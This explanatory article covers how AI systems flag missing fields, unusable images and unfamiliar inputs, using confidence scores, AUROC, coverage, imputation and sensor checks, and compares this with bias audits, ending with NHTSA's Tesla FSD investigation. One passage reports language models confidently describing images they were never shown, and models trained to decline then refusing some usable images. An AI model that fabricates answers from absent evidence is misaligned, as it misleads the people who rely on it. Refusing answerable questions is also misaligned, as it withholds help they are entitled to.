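# How AI systems detect missing data and conditions that reduce their accuracy, and how this compares with human audits for bias

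## What it means for an AI system to notice its own weak cases

Machine-learning systems that read X-rays, screen job applications or answer questions about contracts do worse on some cases than on others. Self-diagnosis is any automated check, run by an AI system or software attached to it, that signals when the system's output on a case or a stream of cases may be unreliable. The check can be a simple rule that looks for an empty box on a form, or a second model that predicts the first one's mistakes. People also look for weaknesses from outside, and a test of whether a system treats groups of people differently is usually called a bias audit. Self-diagnosis and bias audits overlap only in part, because software mostly looks for answers that could be wrong, while auditors can also object to the choice of what the system predicts.

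### How a model produces an answer and a score

A model is a mathematical function. Developers fit it to a training set, a collection of inputs with their correct labels, by adjusting the function's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels closely. Take a classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs. It receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, computes a raw score z for each class, and turns the raw scores into shares with a formula called softmax:

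share of class i = exp(z_i) / (sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j)

Raw scores of 2 for cat and 0 for dog give shares of 0.88 and 0.12. The system outputs "cat" and uses 0.88 as its confidence score, an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. In a calibrated model, 88% of answers with this score would be right, but many standard models are not calibrated.

The shares a classifier assigns to its classes always add up to one. As *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) points out, this means the classifier cannot answer "none of the above", so it assigns even an unfamiliar kind of input to a known class, possibly with very high confidence. A classifier trained on cats and dogs will label a fox, or a black frame from a camera with its lens cap on, as a cat or a dog. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, calls the premise behind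 this the closed-set assumption, under which the classes in the training data are the only ones in the world. A model can also miss blank fields in a table. Many models cannot run on blanks, so software first fills them with estimates, often the average of the other records, in a process called imputation. Unless the software also marks the filled fields, the model receives the estimates as ordinary numbers.

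A language model has no fixed list of classes and could reply that a picture is missing, but often it does not. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, about images that they had not supplied. On average the models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time, and most did so 90–100% of the time when given instructions of a kind common in model testing. A model can therefore diagnose melanoma from a skin photograph that failed to upload. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, found rates of 57.3–75.0% across 14 models that lacked relevant visual evidence. Training can reduce this behaviour considerably. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes models trained on blank and mismatched images, with refusal as the correct response.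 Their rate of unsupported answers fell from 45–88% to 3–18%, but they also refused to answer questions about some usable images.

### Signal, threshold, flag, action

Detectors differ greatly in what they measure, but they share a structure. Each computes a signal, which is a number such as the count of empty fields, the blurriness of an image, the distance to the nearest training example, or one minus the confidence score. Someone sets a threshold for that number. When the signal crosses the threshold the detector raises a flag, and the flag triggers an action. With s(x) for the signal on input x and λ for the threshold, the rule is:

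flag x if s(x) ≥ λ; otherwise let it pass

For a confidence score the direction reverses, and a low value raises the flag.

Developers can place the detector before the model, after it, or inside it. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can decline to answer, describes a filter that checks only the input, before the model runs. Such a filter works with any model and makes it easy to see why it rejected a case, but it has no information about which inputs the model handles poorly, so it is typically used to catch inputs unlike the training data. A detector that reads the model's output can also catch hard cases that resemble the training data, though it is only as good as the confidence score it reads. Developers can also make refusal one of the model's possible outputs, which requires them to design the training around it.

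Most commonly, the system withholds its answer, and the case goes to a person, goes back for more information, or drops out. What the next person can do with the case matters as much as the flag. Henning (2026), in *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a factory camera placed at an angle where dust and an impurity look the same. More labelled photographs will not help the model, but a worker can turn the part and look again. A worker who had only the photograph would have much the same trouble telling them apart as the model does.

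### False alarms, misses and AUROC

A detector of weak cases can raise a false alarm, by flagging a case the model handles correctly, or miss a bad case. Making the detector more sensitive reduces misses but adds false alarms, and a poor detector can produce many of both. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a widely deployed hospital alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening condition. In external tests, the alarm raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients and still failed to identify 67% of those who had sepsis. It monitors patients rather than its own reliability, but a detector of weak cases involves the same trade-off and the same risk that staff tire of the alerts.

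AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, lets researchers compare detectors without first choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of bad cases caught against the share of good cases wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a random bad case scores above a random good one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. If two bad cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and three good ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the bad case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one bad and one good case, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

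A detector with a high AUROC can still have serious problems in use. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits and then showed it pictures of clothing, which it could not classify correctly. The network's uncertainty separated digits from clothing with an AUROC of 0.97, but it was very low for some of the clothing. AUROC also doesn't account for how rare the bad cases are. If 100 cases in 10,000 are bad, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest produces 90 correct flags and 495 false ones.

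Test results also depend on what counts as a bad case, which is a wrong answer in some studies and an input from a foreign source in others. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) benchmarked fourteen methods on several such tasks and found that some methods ranked near the top on one task and near the bottom on another. A detector's AUROC for spotting foreign inputs is therefore weak evidence of how well it will spot errors.

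### Coverage and selective risk

Once a system can abstain, its overall error rate no longer describes it well. Two numbers do the job together. Coverage is the share of cases on which the system gives an answer, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

coverage = cases answered / all cases

selective risk = wrong answers given / cases answered

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes selective risk as the risk of a "silent" failure, meaning a wrong answer that the system did not withhold.

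Suppose a model would get 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. It abstains on the 200 cases where its confidence is lowest, which include 60 of the 100 it would get wrong.

| | Model wrong | Model right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Answered | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The system answers 800 of 1,000 cases, so coverage is 80%. Of those answers, 40 are wrong, so selective risk is 5%, half the original 10%. Those 40 errors still go out without a warning. The system also withholds 140 correct answers (false alarms), which nobody receives unless someone redoes the work. Withholding 200 cases at random would have removed about 20 errors and left about 80 in 800, still 10%, so the whole gain comes from the ranking. A perfect ranking would have needed only 100 abstentions to bring the error rate to zero, at 90% coverage.

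Each threshold gives a different pair of risk and coverage values, and plotting them all produces a risk–coverage curve. Studies often report only a point or two from it. For example, *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) gives the risk at 80% and 90% coverage. Neither risk nor coverage means much alone, since a system can reach a very low error rate by answering almost nothing. Both are also averages over everyone, and the 5% may combine quite different rates for different groups of people.

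### Four ways for a case to go wrong

A model that estimates from a patient's record how urgently the patient needs a doctor may be unreliable for several reasons. The record may be incomplete, for example because nobody entered the blood pressure. The patient may be unlike those in the training records, such as a child when all the records came from adults. The case may be inherently ambiguous, because patients with identical records have different outcomes. The model may also be systematically wrong about a kind of case. If the training records understate how often some illness strikes women, the model will reproduce the mistake with full confidence.

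These four failures call for different remedies. A missing value has to be found. For unfamiliar inputs, developers can collect more training data of that kind. Researchers call the uncertainty that such data would remove epistemic, and the uncertainty that would remain aleatoric. Ambiguity is aleatoric, so more records of the same type do not reduce it. But the boundary between the two depends on what is measured. Henning points out that someone who has measured the throw can treat a coin toss as a physics problem rather than a 50/50 guess. Hendrickx and colleagues likewise note that a case may be ambiguous because the data leave out some feature, and that a broken sensor can produce an input unlike anything in training. In practice, one fault may trigger several detectors or the wrong one.

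Systematic error is the hardest of the four to detect from within because the same fitted function produces both the answer and the confidence score, so whatever makes the answer wrong often raises the confidence too. The score also discards much of what the model computes. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) showed that in an image network that represents each picture by 768 internal numbers, small changes to those numbers affect the confidence along only one of 768 directions. Differences along the other 767 may separate a right answer from a wrong one but leave the score nearly unchanged.

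Contracts often redefine ordinary words. One agreement, for example, uses "Trademarks" to mean only the names in an attached list. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) asked language models about such words without showing them the definitions. On a set of invented vocabularies, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 44.2% of questions about redefined common words wrong, against 14.8% for words in their usual meaning. For the stronger GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 36.5% and 4.2%. In a larger set, DeepSeek first got 229 questions wrong, and on 93 of them it repeated the same wrong answer in all ten further attempts. On the redefined words, disagreement between repeated answers identified DeepSeek's errors with an AUROC of 0.557, and its stated confidence did so with an AUROC of 0.463, where 0.5 is chance. The input is incomplete, and supplying the source definition fixes most of the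 errors, but nothing in the question looks incomplete, so the model behaves like a system with a settled false belief. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), on machine learning in physics, argues more generally that the usual diagnostics cannot detect some faults in a model, and that the remedy is to turn these into known faults that somebody can measure.

### Two senses of bias

The word "bias" covers two complaints about AI systems. One is unequal error, where a system is right more often for one group than for another. Computer scientists writing in The Conversation described face-analysis software from US companies that did best on white men and worst on dark-skinned women, while systems from China tended to do worse on white faces. They traced both patterns to the mix of faces in the training data. An overall average can hide such gaps. For example, a model that is right for 95% of 900 people and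 60% of another 100 is right for 91.5% overall.

The other complaint is that the target or outcome is harmful, which can be true even when every prediction is accurate. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) cites a 2019 finding by Obermeyer and colleagues that a health-management algorithm introduced substantial racial bias by using the cost of care as a stand-in for the need for care. If one group receives less treatment for the same illness, its recorded costs are lower, and a model that predicts costs perfectly will rank its members as less in need. A detector that looks for wrong predictions would not flag this. Fairness researchers use separate measures for the two complaints. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, contrasts equalized odds, which requires equal error rates across groups, with statistical parity, which requires that each group receive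 favourable decisions at the same rate, whether or not the predictions are correct.

In a human bias audit, people run a planned test of whether a system treats groups differently, using groups and standards that the auditors choose or the law sets. Scholars quoted in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) define an audit more broadly, as an independent assessment of a target against stated expectations, aimed at accountability. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires a yearly bias audit of software that substantially assists hiring or promotion decisions. The auditor must have no stake in the tool or its vendor, and must at least compute each group's impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. In the city's worked example, the tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), which gives women a ratio of 0.979.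 The required calculation does not measure whether the tool picked the right people, and according to guidance in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law itself requires no particular action on the result. The example also lists 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. The auditor reports their number but leaves them out of the ratios.

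## Detecting missing fields in records and tables

Software can easily count blank fields, much as the auditor in New York's example counts the people whose sex or race is unknown. It is harder to tell whether a blank matters, because that depends on what the missing value would have been and on why nobody recorded it.

### Why a value is missing

A hospital record might have fields for a patient's age, blood pressure and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood during severe illness. Statisticians distinguish three processes that could leave the lactate field blank. The variable M equals 1 if the lactate value is missing and 0 if it is present.

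- Missing completely at random (MCAR): P(M = 1) is the same for every patient. A laboratory technician forgets to enter some results, whoever the patient is.
- Missing at random (MAR): P(M = 1) depends only on values that the record does contain. Staff order the test mainly for patients with low blood pressure, and the record shows the blood pressure.
- Missing not at random (MNAR): P(M = 1) depends on the missing value itself, even among patients whose recorded values match. A doctor skips the test because the patient looks well and the lactate is probably normal.

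The forgetful technician and the skipped lactate test are examples from *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* (2025). Digitale, Franzon and colleagues think missing data in health records is probably MNAR.

Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) write in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* that nobody can distinguish data missing at random (MAR) from data missing not at random (MNAR) using observational data alone. For example, suppose 1,000 patients have the same age and blood pressure. The hospital measured lactate in 600 of them and found it high in 180, or 30%. If the other 400 values are missing at random, about 120 of them would be high too. If doctors skipped the patients who looked well, perhaps only 20 would be. The hospital's table is identical in both cases, so no calculation on it can tell them apart.

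Statistical tests can answer some narrower questions. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) describes Little's 1988 test, which can refute MCAR. For example, if patients without a lactate result have higher blood pressure than the rest, the gaps are not completely random. The test is weak when a table has many different combinations of missing fields, according to *Prediction Pipeline Selection for Incomplete Clinical Data*. Data can also contradict a version of MAR defined variable by variable, but can never confirm it. To settle the question for the 400 patients, the hospital would need outside information, such as results from stored blood samples.

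### Rules for blank, impossible and stand-in values

The simplest detectors are rules attached to a database's schema, the description of what each column may hold. A rule can require that a field is filled, that it contains a date or a number, or that the number lies in a given range. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues, 2026) defines 35 types of error and error indicator, and such rules can catch many of them. Its example table of employees includes a salary of −65,000, which breaks any sensible range rule. It also defines a partly empty record as one in which the share of missing values exceeds a set limit. A limit of 25% would flag a four-field record with two blanks.

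Schema rules need no training data, but they need a list of expected fields. They can't detect what is missing from a blinded camera's image or from a question that omits a necessary fact, because neither has an empty field.

Rules can also lead people to hide gaps. In one of the catalogue's examples, a new employee has not provided a tax number, and the required field contains 12 345 678 901. The entry satisfies the rule, so the rule can no longer detect the gap. Bhadauria and colleagues call this a disguised missing value. Other common examples are 999, −1, "Unknown" and the phone number 000-000-0000.

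Software can search for values that stand in for missing data by using a list of known codes or looking for a value that occurs suspiciously often, but lists cause false alarms. *ptype* (2019) presents a program that works out what kind of data a column holds. It recognises −99 as a code for missing data, but it can also flag −1 or −99 where the number is genuine. In a medical table described in *Data Engineering for Data Analytics* (2020), some columns used both a blank and a 0 to mean that nobody had performed the test. In another column, 0 could be a real result, and only someone who knows the test can tell whether it is. Bhadauria and colleagues warn that detection may be impossible when a stand-in occurs only a few times and resembles the ordinary values. If a nurse enters a blood pressure of 120 without measuring it, a rule cannot distinguish that entry from a real reading.

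### When a gap is itself informative

Once software has found the gaps, it can pass their positions to the model as a missingness mask. The mask adds one input per field, set to 1 if the value is missing and 0 if it is present. The software can then put any number in a blank lactate field, because the mask marks that number as filler.

A mask also lets the model learn from the absence. Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, give the example of a model that predicts severe brain injury partly from whether the patient takes blood thinners. Patients with a brain injury may be unable to report their medication, so a blank makes the injury more likely. The model can estimate either of two probabilities:

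without the mask: P(injury | observed values)

with the mask: P(injury | observed values, which values are missing)

A model can predict an outcome from only the values present in a record, or from those values and which fields are blank. When the blanks help predict the outcome, the two predictions differ, and the second is more accurate on average. The second also requires weaker assumptions. Developers can estimate it even when values are missing not at random, because every training record shows which of its fields are blank.

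In the intensive-care records that Jeanselme and colleagues studied, patients who died had more test orders on their first day than those who survived (7.6 against 5.7 on average), which suggests that doctors monitored the sicker patients more closely. The researchers predicted short-term survival from laboratory results, and adding a mask raised the AUROC from 0.738 to 0.786. (The AUROC here measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, rather than how well a detector finds errors.)

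The gain can be larger when experts know where a value ought to be. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues, 2026) studies the seismic network that monitors the nuclear test ban treaty. The network's software proposes events from the stations that detected a signal and ignores the stations that didn't. Experts rejected more than 58% of the proposed events in the dataset. The researchers used physics and past data to estimate π, the probability that a station would detect an event of the proposed size and location, and added up log(1 − π) over the stations that detected nothing. Such a station contributes −2.3 if π = 0.9 but only −0.1 if π = 0.1, so a missing detection lowers the total much more where a signal was likely.

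The test covered 61,658 proposed events. A simple model that used depth, magnitude and station counts had an AUROC of 0.865. Adding a measure of how well the recorded signals fitted the physics raised it to 0.876, and adding scores for the stations that detected the event and those that did not raised it to 0.925. With the threshold set to keep 95% of real events, the share of false events rejected rose from 30% to 59%.

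This depends on fields being blank for the same reasons as in the training data. Suppose that 2% of patients without a lactate result deteriorate, compared with 20% of those with one. If a software fault then stops results from reaching the record, a model that has learned to associate missing results with low risk will assign a low risk to patients in danger. Catoire and colleagues call such a change missingness shift and warn that it can eliminate the mask's advantage. Developers can also cause it by tracking down missing values for the training data when nobody will do so in ordinary use.

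Digitale and colleagues left masks out of their models partly because changes in practice can break them, and they advise closely monitoring missingness patterns where a model may exploit them. A weekly count of blank lactate fields would detect the software fault, but not a change in why patients go untested if the share untested stays the same. Developers can also prepare a model for changes in missingness during training. *MIRRAMS* (2025) describes a method that hides extra values during training to imitate unseen patterns of missingness. Models trained this way consistently outperformed existing methods when the patterns changed between training and testing.

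### Filling a gap without hiding the uncertainty

A single unmarked estimate hides the gap. In multiple imputation, the software instead draws many plausible values, runs the model on each completed record and averages the results. This approximates the following sum:

risk = sum over possible values v of (risk if the missing value is v) × P(v | observed values)

Suppose a patient's lactate is missing. The risk of a serious complication is 0.6 if lactate is high, which has probability 0.3, and 0.1 if it is low. The average is:

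0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.18 + 0.07 = 0.25

For example, a patient's lactate result is missing, and doctors treat patients whose risk exceeds 0.2. There is a 70% chance that the lactate is low, which would put the risk at 0.1, and a 30% chance that the risk is 0.6. The average is 0.25, so software that outputs only the average recommends treatment without showing the 70% chance that the patient is below the threshold. Software that fills in the most likely value, low, outputs 0.1 and recommends no treatment, despite the 30% chance that the risk is 0.6.

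One useful signal is the share of completions that lead to a different decision from the average. For this patient it is 0.7, which would exceed any reasonable flag threshold, so the natural next step is to request the lactate test. Another patient might have a risk of 0.32 with high lactate and 0.22 with low. The average is again 0.25, but both values favour treatment, so the signal is zero and the gap needs no flag, whereas a system that only counted blank fields would treat the two patients the same way.

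The benefit of testing can be compared with its cost. A treatment threshold of 0.2 implies that one needed treatment does as much good as four needless ones do harm. Of 1,000 patients like the first, 700 have low lactate, and 70 of those need treatment. Treating all 700 means 630 needless treatments, which do as much harm as 157.5 needed ones do good. Subtracting the 70 needed treatments leaves a net loss equal to 87.5 needed treatments. Testing first avoids that loss, but requires the expense and delay of 1,000 tests.

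The probability of 0.3 is the weak point because it comes from patients who had the test. If doctors skip the test for people who look well, the true figure for this patient could be 0.05. The average risk would then be 0.125, and the advice would change to no treatment. Drawing more completions does not reveal this problem, because they all come from the same estimate. The developer can instead vary the probability by hand and see that the advice changes once it drops below 0.2.

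Most research on imputation measures the accuracy of the filled values or the final predictions under easy conditions. *Prediction Pipeline Selection for Incomplete Clinical Data* cites a review of 46 studies on health records in which missing completely at random (MCAR), the least realistic process, was the most commonly simulated, at 63%. Digitale and colleagues used all three missingness processes to delete values from the records of 886 children on ventilators, creating 300 incomplete datasets for each of two outcomes. Repeating the last measured value generally gave the best predictions, ahead of most versions of multiple imputation with 30 draws. The amount of missing data mattered more than the process behind it.

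That result is probably partly due to the intensive care setting, where staff measure patients often. The researchers had also filled the original gaps partly from neighbouring measurements, which may have favoured the method, although it still did well on values that staff had measured. Repeating an old value also carries a risk that accuracy scores do not show. Unless the software stores the value's age, a reading from yesterday looks like one from this morning.

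### Models that accept or avoid gaps

Some models can make predictions from records with missing values. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of tests, such as whether lactate is above 2, and each test sends the case down one of two branches. During training, some versions also learn a default branch for cases where the value is missing. Gradient boosting, a popular method that adds up the predictions of many small trees, often works this way. In the study by Digitale and colleagues, it gave reasonable predictions without imputation. But the output is an ordinary probability, which doesn't show whether the case took a default branch.

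Stempfle, Matsson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values*, trained models to need missing values less often. Training minimises the sum:

prediction error + α × ρ

Here ρ is the model's missingness reliance, the share of cases in which it has to use at least one missing or imputed value, and α sets how strong the penalty on ρ is. In a tree, the penalty discourages testing a field that is often blank in the cases that reach that test. A linear model multiplies each field by a weight and adds up the results, and the penalty on each weight grows with how often its field is missing.

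The researchers illustrate this with two trees for diagnosing cognitive impairment. The ordinary tree starts with a measurement from a brain scan that 77% of patients never had, and has an AUROC of 0.74. The missingness-avoiding tree starts with a score from a short cognitive test and uses the scan only for patients who scored low. It has an AUROC of 0.73 and never needs a value that is missing from a patient's record.

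They tested the method on six datasets of 676 to 10,549 records, covering high blood pressure, dementia, breast cancer, sore throats, national life expectancy and credit risk. They chose the model with the lowest reliance among the candidates that kept at least 95% of the best AUROC. The table gives their results on four datasets for random forests, which combine the outputs of many trees.

| Task | Ordinary forest: AUROC | Ordinary forest: reliance | Missingness-avoiding forest: AUROC | Missingness-avoiding forest: reliance |
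|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in dementia diagnosis | 0.750 | 66.1% | 0.780 | 3.2% |
| Credit risk | 0.773 | 65.4% | 0.763 | 5.8% |
| Life expectancy | 0.978 | 82.8% | 0.972 | 24.2% |
| High blood pressure | 0.816 | 100.0% | 0.840 | 0.2% |

A linear model of credit risk showed the clearest loss, with its AUROC falling from 0.791 to 0.758 as its reliance on missing values fell from 75.4% to 5.7%. The method needs some pattern in which values are missing. If every field goes missing independently, a model that always uses a field missing in 20% of records has a reliance of at least 20%. Stempfle and colleagues also expect the method to work less well when values are missing not at random, when absence is informative, and when recording habits change.

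Software can also calculate reliance on missing values for a single case, so it could flag only predictions that used one. This would remove many pointless flags for blank fields, but unflagged predictions could still be wrong. For example, a patient who does well on the cognitive test would get a prediction without a flag, even if the missing scan would have shown disease.

### When a failed component counts as evidence

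Gaps also arise inside AI systems when one part fails to deliver its result to another. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) examined their own system for recognising AI-generated images. Three detectors produce five scores from 0 (real) to 1 (AI-generated), and a gradient-boosted model combines them. In an early version, a detector that could not read an image returned 0.0. The combining model received this as a confident score for "real", and the system did not warn the user.

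The developers changed the code so that a failed detector returned a blank and the system marked its verdict as degraded. They ran the new version on 2,080 images, but no detector failed, so they created failures themselves. First they deleted scores at random for 2,000 pictures of faces and gave the remaining scores to a combining model trained on complete scores. With half the scores deleted, the model's accuracy fell from 98% to 73% when the missing scores were left blank, 70% when they were replaced with zeros and 84% when they were replaced with each detector's average score. Retraining the model on data with gaps brought all three figures to about 90%.

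Next they ran the deployed system on 14 constructed files, including an empty file, a text file named as an image, and images with extreme dimensions. On three files every detector failed, and the system correctly gave no verdict. Most of the others caused no problems, but on two the system contradicted the detectors that still worked. On a one-pixel image, four of the five scores were missing and the fifth was 0.019, which means "real", yet the system gave a 99.85% probability that the image was AI-generated. On an image 4,096 pixels by 3, the two remaining scores were 0.28 and 0.22, and the system gave a probability of 99.91%.

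The deployed combining model had no blanks in its training data, so its default branches for missing values were arbitrary. It returned 0.9995 when all five scores were blank and 0.0006 when all five were zero, although a neutral answer would have been about 0.5. The fix had therefore replaced one unjustified near-certain result with another. The system marked both verdicts as degraded but still displayed the near-certain number beside the warning.

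Random deletion had made the problem look milder than it was, because real failures cluster. Three of the five scores come from versions of one detector that share a preprocessing step, so all three were missing for both images. Singh and colleagues recommend a fixed rule, outside the learned model, that gives no verdict unless at least two different kinds of detector return scores. This rule would withhold a verdict on the one-pixel image. On the narrow image, two kinds still return scores, and averaging them gives 0.25, or "real". Only these two cases support the rule, but it does not require developers to have foreseen each fault and trained for it.

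### Gaps that fall unevenly on groups

Jeanselme and colleagues describe three ways in which one group's medical records can have more gaps than another's. People with poor access to care get fewer tests. Doctors following guidelines based on one group's symptoms may not test patients from another group in which the disease causes different symptoms. Doctors may also record a value only when they expect it to be abnormal, and that expectation can depend on the patient's group.

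The records covered 36,296 adults in intensive care and 67 kinds of laboratory test. On the first day, staff placed an average of 5.2 test orders for Black patients and 5.9 for others, 5.5 for women and 6.0 for men, and 5.7 for publicly insured patients and 6.1 for privately insured ones. Medical differences may explain some of this. Every group had results for about 40 or 41 different tests, but the results were more recent for some groups than for others. Counting blank fields would reveal almost none of this difference.

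The choice of imputation method then affected who would get care. The researchers assumed a hospital would give extra care to the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk of death. They compared two forms of multiple imputation, one of which also used the patient's group to estimate missing values. The two methods had almost equal overall AUROCs, at 0.742 and 0.738. But using the group halved the rate at which Black patients received priority and doubled the gap by which high-risk Black patients were missed more often than others. The same method gave the smallest such gap between women and men. In simulations, no method was best for the disadvantaged group under all three causes of missingness, and adding a mask helped under one cause and hurt under another. These patterns may not hold in other hospitals, but they show that overall accuracy is a poor basis for choosing an imputation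 method. Developers need to compare results across groups, which requires recording each patient's group.

People can also be missing from a table. In an example from Bhadauria and colleagues, a company's table of training certificates lacks many of those earned by contract workers because departments reported them inconsistently. The existing rows may be complete, so checks for blank fields find nothing. A detector can compare each group's share of the table with an expected share, such as its share of the payroll, and flag differences above a threshold. Somebody has to choose the groups, supply the expected shares and judge the result, since an imbalance is not always an error. For example, breast cancer records contain few men because few men get the disease.

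## Detecting degraded sensors and unusable images

A camera pointed at a low sun still records a value for every pixel, so a check for missing values won't detect the problem. Software has to examine the pixel values or consult another instrument to decide whether the image shows enough of the scene.

### Scoring the image itself

The simplest image-quality scores need no training. Software can measure blur by how abruptly brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. For a pixel in a row, one such measure is:

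change = left neighbour + right neighbour − 2 × the pixel itself

Software can check for blur by comparing each pixel's brightness with that of its neighbors. In a single row of pixels, it adds the two neighbors' values and subtracts twice the pixel's own value. On the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), a sharp edge might read 10, 10, 200, 200, and the two middle pixels give 190 and −190. Out of focus, the same edge might read 10, 70, 140, 200, and the middle pixels give only 10 and −10. The software repeats the calculation in two dimensions across the image and takes the variance of the results, a measure of how widely they spread. Low variance suggests blur, but a sharp photograph of a blank wall also has low variance. Electronic noise in a dark image raises the variance without adding detail.

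Software can detect glare by counting the pixels at or near 255, where the sensor has reached its limit and no longer registers differences in brightness. The position of those pixels matters more than their number, because glare over 3% of the image may hide the car ahead, while glare over 20% may hide only sky. Software can detect a blocked lens by comparing successive frames. As a vehicle moves, the scenery shifts across the image, but a patch of mud on the lens stays in place. This check can mistake fog for a blocked lens because fog also looks much the same from one frame to the next.

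Developers can instead train a second model on images that people have labelled usable or unusable. This model can combine many clues, and its labels can reflect the task, since a photograph too blurred for reading number plates may be fine for counting cars. It may do badly in conditions missing from its training images, such as a dust storm. A quality score, learned or not, will also not flag a sharp, well-lit picture of something absent from the main model's training data, so developers need a different kind of detector for such images.

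### Comparing one sensor with another

A quality score uses the same image that it is supposed to judge. A second kind of sensor provides separate evidence. Radar, for example, measures distance from the echoes of radio waves, and glare does not affect it. A car with both can apply a rule such as:

flag if |camera distance − radar distance| > 3σ

Here σ is the typical difference between the two measurements in good conditions. If σ is 4 metres, the threshold is 12 metres. If the camera software estimates that the nearest vehicle is 95 metres away and the radar measures 60, the difference is 35 metres and the rule raises a flag. The flag doesn't show which sensor is wrong. Radar can also fail, for example when metal signs and bridges produce strong echoes, so developers still have to decide what the car does when the two disagree.

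A car with several cameras can also compare their images, and overlapping views will often reveal mud on one lens. But fog affects all the cameras, and low sun affects every camera that faces it. The car may then wrongly detect an empty road from every camera, so comparing them won't reveal the error. Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in their detector of AI-generated images, where three scores went missing together because they shared a preprocessing step. A car with only one type of sensor has no other source of data that is likely to keep working when those sensors fail.

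Software can still compare the camera's current image with recent frames. If a car was 40 metres ahead a second ago and is suddenly missing from the image, the software has reason to flag a problem. This check only works for vehicles the software has already detected.

Shared causes of failure can also make a detector look much better in testing than it is. Suppose that in low sun a driving system misses the car ahead in 1 of every 100 encounters, and its glare detector fails to raise a flag in 1 of every 100. If the two failures are independent, the system misses a car without a warning once in 10,000 encounters, but if the same intense glare causes both, the rate could be as high as 1 in 100. Developers can't tell which is true by measuring each part separately. They need to test the detector on the cases that the main system gets wrong, because its average performance on glare may be a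 poor guide to how well it does on those.

### Checking the operating conditions

Engineers can also write down the conditions in which a system is supposed to work, called its operational design domain, and have software check them continuously. The list might cover road type, speed, rainfall and visibility. Some checks are easy, because a car can measure its own speed and look up the road on a map. Visibility is harder to measure, but a rule for it can start from the distance needed to stop:

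stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

In this formula, v is speed, t is the delay before braking starts and a is the deceleration. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with a delay of 1.5 seconds and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 45 + 75 = 120 metres. If fog cuts visibility to 80 metres, the car is outside its permitted conditions at that speed. Slowing to about 84 km/h would bring it back within them, so the car can sometimes slow down instead of handing control to the driver.

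The check is only as accurate as its estimate of visibility. If that estimate comes from the cameras, dense fog or glare may corrupt it along with the rest of their data. A rule also can't cover a condition that nobody listed. But a written list lets outsiders compare what the developer promised with what the system did, which is harder when the limits exist only as thresholds inside the software.

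### The Tesla investigation

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver remains responsible. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, which is highly critical of the company, reports that Tesla's engineers had advised against this. The Star's *US agency deepens probe into Tesla self-driving technology* (2026) notes that the approach could give Tesla a large cost advantage if it works.

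Tesla sent its cars a software update with a "degradation detection system", meant to recognise when the cameras' view was impaired and alert the driver. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating that system since 17 October 2024. Its inquiry began with four crashes and about 2.4 million vehicles. On 18 March 2026 the agency closed this first stage and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, numbered EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, including models from 2025 and 2026.

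By then the agency had identified nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes of this kind, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

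These crashes fit the pattern of a shared failure, in which the same loss of visibility impairs both the driving software and the detector that should warn the driver. The detector did not give a warning in time in the conditions it was meant to detect. The agency has not published a technical explanation, so the detector may instead have had enough information but applied too high a threshold.

Tesla started work on an improved detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported to NHTSA a fatal crash that had happened on 28 November 2023. According to Tesla's own analysis, the improved version might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA is concerned about both the original detector and the updated one. In March 2026 it still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

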